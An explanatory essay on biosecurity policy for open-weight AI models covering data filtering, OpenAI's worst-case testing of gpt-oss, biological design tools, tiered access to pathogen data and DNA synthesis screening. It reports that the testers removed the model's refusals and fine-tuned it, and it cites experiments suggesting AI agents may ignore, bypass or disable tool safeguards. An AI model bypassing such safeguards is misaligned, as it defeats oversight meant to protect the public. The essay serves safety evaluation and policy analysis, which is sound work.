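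The experiment provides little evidence about the loss to science. O'Brien and colleagues used high-school and college questions to check that useful biology knowledge remained after filtering, but they left out virology and medical genomics because those subjects overlapped too much with the hazardous material. The test therefore could not detect a loss in the vaccine researcher's field, where the filter was most likely to cause one. A closed developer could make up for such a loss by giving vetted users a separate library of the removed material, but an open developer can't control who gets that library once it is public.

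Removing only part of the biology text seems to achieve much less. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology sources when it trained gpt-oss, and also filtered out some hazardous material. Wallace and colleagues compared the result with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology text had not been reduced in this way, and found that the two did about equally well on biology. They were different models, so this was not a controlled experiment, but the result is plausible because a fact that appears in a thousand documents will usually remain in the training data after a developer discards half of them.

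### Testing for the worst case before release

An ordinary safety test of an open model measures the published version, although an attacker can change it. Wallace and colleagues instead tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could. They assumed the attacker was a skilled team that had a large computing budget but could not build such a model itself. They removed the model's refusals, then trained it further on biology and on searching the web.

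The altered version of gpt-oss beat human experts on one set of written questions about biological threats, on which the original had scored zero because it refused to answer. It was much worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It scored one point higher than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its High threshold, on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach High, and the company released gpt-oss in August 2025.

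OpenAI also gave more weight than usual to what the model would add beyond the models already available. On SecureBio's tests, the altered gpt-oss scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek-R1 with web access. The true difference was probably smaller, because Wallace and colleagues did not give the other models the same extra training.

This comparison can justify a release that changes little, but it works badly as a standing rule. The next developer could publish a model five points better than gpt-oss, and the one after that could add another five. Each release would look minor compared with the last, but ten of them would add up to a large change. A fixed limit, such as OpenAI's High threshold, prevents this if developers keep to it. They would also need to leave a margin below the limit, because better training methods and tools will appear in the years that people can still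 download the model.

If a model fails the test, the developer can delay it or keep the parameters private. OpenAI postponed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes the company's Aidan Clark: "This one can't be deprecated." The delay lasted only a few weeks. A developer could also offer a hosted version first and publish the parameters after seeing how people use it.

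Keeping models closed also has disadvantages. Open models let hospitals keep patient data on site and let scientists repeat an analysis years later with exactly the same model. Mozilla describes East African farmers who use a small open model to diagnose cassava disease without a phone signal. None of these uses requires detailed knowledge of how to alter viruses, which is a reason to filter that knowledge out of a model's training data rather than keep the whole model private. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban would have done little about models published in China, which include the most capable open models.

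### Biological design tools

Biological design tools are a concern alongside language models. These specialized models learn from genetic sequences or protein structures instead of ordinary text, and can predict what a change will do or propose new designs. Most are already open. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a summary of that year's International AI Safety Report, reports that only 3% of 375 surveyed tools had any safeguards. Of the best-performing tools, 23% had high potential for misuse and 61.5% of those were fully open, so about one in seven of the best-performing tools was both.

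These tools used to require expertise in both biology and computing. An AI agent can now supply some of that expertise by choosing a tool, preparing the data, running the program and interpreting the output, as Claude did in Anthropic's protein-binder experiment. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes the danger that agents will let more people use existing abilities from the danger that they will help experts design things that neither the agent nor the tool could produce alone. The first seems closer, since agents could already select and operate several tools in early tests.

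Adding a safeguard to each tool probably won't be enough. The Forum cites experiments suggesting that agents may ignore, bypass or disable these safeguards. It also recommends controls on the agent, including extra authorization and human review for risky work, and monitoring of the programs the agent runs rather than just its conversation. A closed developer can apply all of these controls, but nobody can when both the agent and the tool are open, so the gap between open and closed agents matters here too.

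Some companies avoid the problem by not publishing their tools. NTI (2026) reports that a growing number offer design services through a website, which gives scientists fairly broad access to a tool while its parameters stay private. The company can refuse a risky design or check who is requesting it. NTI also warns that when companies keep their best tools entirely to themselves, outsiders know less about what those tools can do.

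### Controlling the most hazardous data

Some developers of open design tools have tried leaving dangerous viruses out of the training data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes the results for two of these tools. ESM3, which designs proteins, did worse on tests involving viruses after its developers excluded viral proteins. Evo 2, which works with whole genomes, did poorly at predicting how changes affect viruses that infect humans. But when researchers trained Evo 2 further on such viruses, it got better at predicting others it had not seen and at recognizing variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity.

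So leaving data out of training works only until someone trains the model on it. Wei (2025) likewise considers it unclear whether filtering can stop determined attackers, and proposes a set of tests, BioRiskEval, to measure how well it resists them. Bloomfield and colleagues see these results as a reason to control the data itself, because if a model needs certain data to become dangerous, an attacker who can't get that data can't easily restore the ability.

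They propose five levels. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. Level 4 covers data on changes that make a potential pandemic virus more transmissible, more harmful or better at evading immunity than its natural form. Scientists who needed the most sensitive data would send their programs to run in a secure computing facility instead of downloading the data. The facility would check any output that left it, and would not release the parameters of models trained on the most hazardous material. Health researchers in England already study patient records in a similar way.

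The proposal covers only newly created data, because public data cannot be withdrawn. This makes it more practical, but attackers can still use the existing databases. The proposal also assumes that experimental results about a virus are much more useful to a model than its sequence alone. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences, and that the levels would need revision if this approach became powerful enough. To avoid slowing the response to an epidemic, they would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak.

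Restricting a small amount of new data could be worthwhile for open science, because it would affect far fewer people than restricting every capable model and could make the models safer to publish. The scientists affected would be those who study dangerous viruses, who already bear most of the burden of AI filters.

### Controls outside AI

Screening DNA orders protects against attackers whether or not they used an AI model, and whichever one they used. Suppliers can check both the sequence and the customer before shipping. According to the Frontier Model Forum, upgraded screening software can detect some hazardous sequences that AI has rewritten, though the software will need to keep adapting as design tools improve. In June 2026, an open letter called for mandatory screening and record-keeping.

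Screening DNA orders also has gaps. An attacker could use a supplier that doesn't screen, just as they could use a model that doesn't refuse, and they may be able to get a pathogen without ordering DNA. The advantage of screening is that it acts on a physical step that a downloaded model can't perform.

Some people conclude that money spent on AI safeguards would do more good in screening, disease surveillance or vaccines. That is probably true of the next dollar of public money, because open models are three to ten months behind and these measures will still work after they catch up. Better surveillance and vaccines would also save lives in natural outbreaks. There seems to be no published comparison of how much risk each option removes per dollar, so this conclusion rests on the reasoning above.

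The availability of open models is a stronger argument for funding DNA synthesis screening than for removing safeguards from closed models. Classifiers now cost little to run, and a company that switched them off would not necessarily give the savings to a DNA supplier. Classifiers also act earlier than screening, while an attacker is still planning and has not ordered any DNA. Their larger drawback is that they block some research, and moving money to screening would not by itself change that. But if screening became reliable and universal, developers could answer more of the questions they now refuse.
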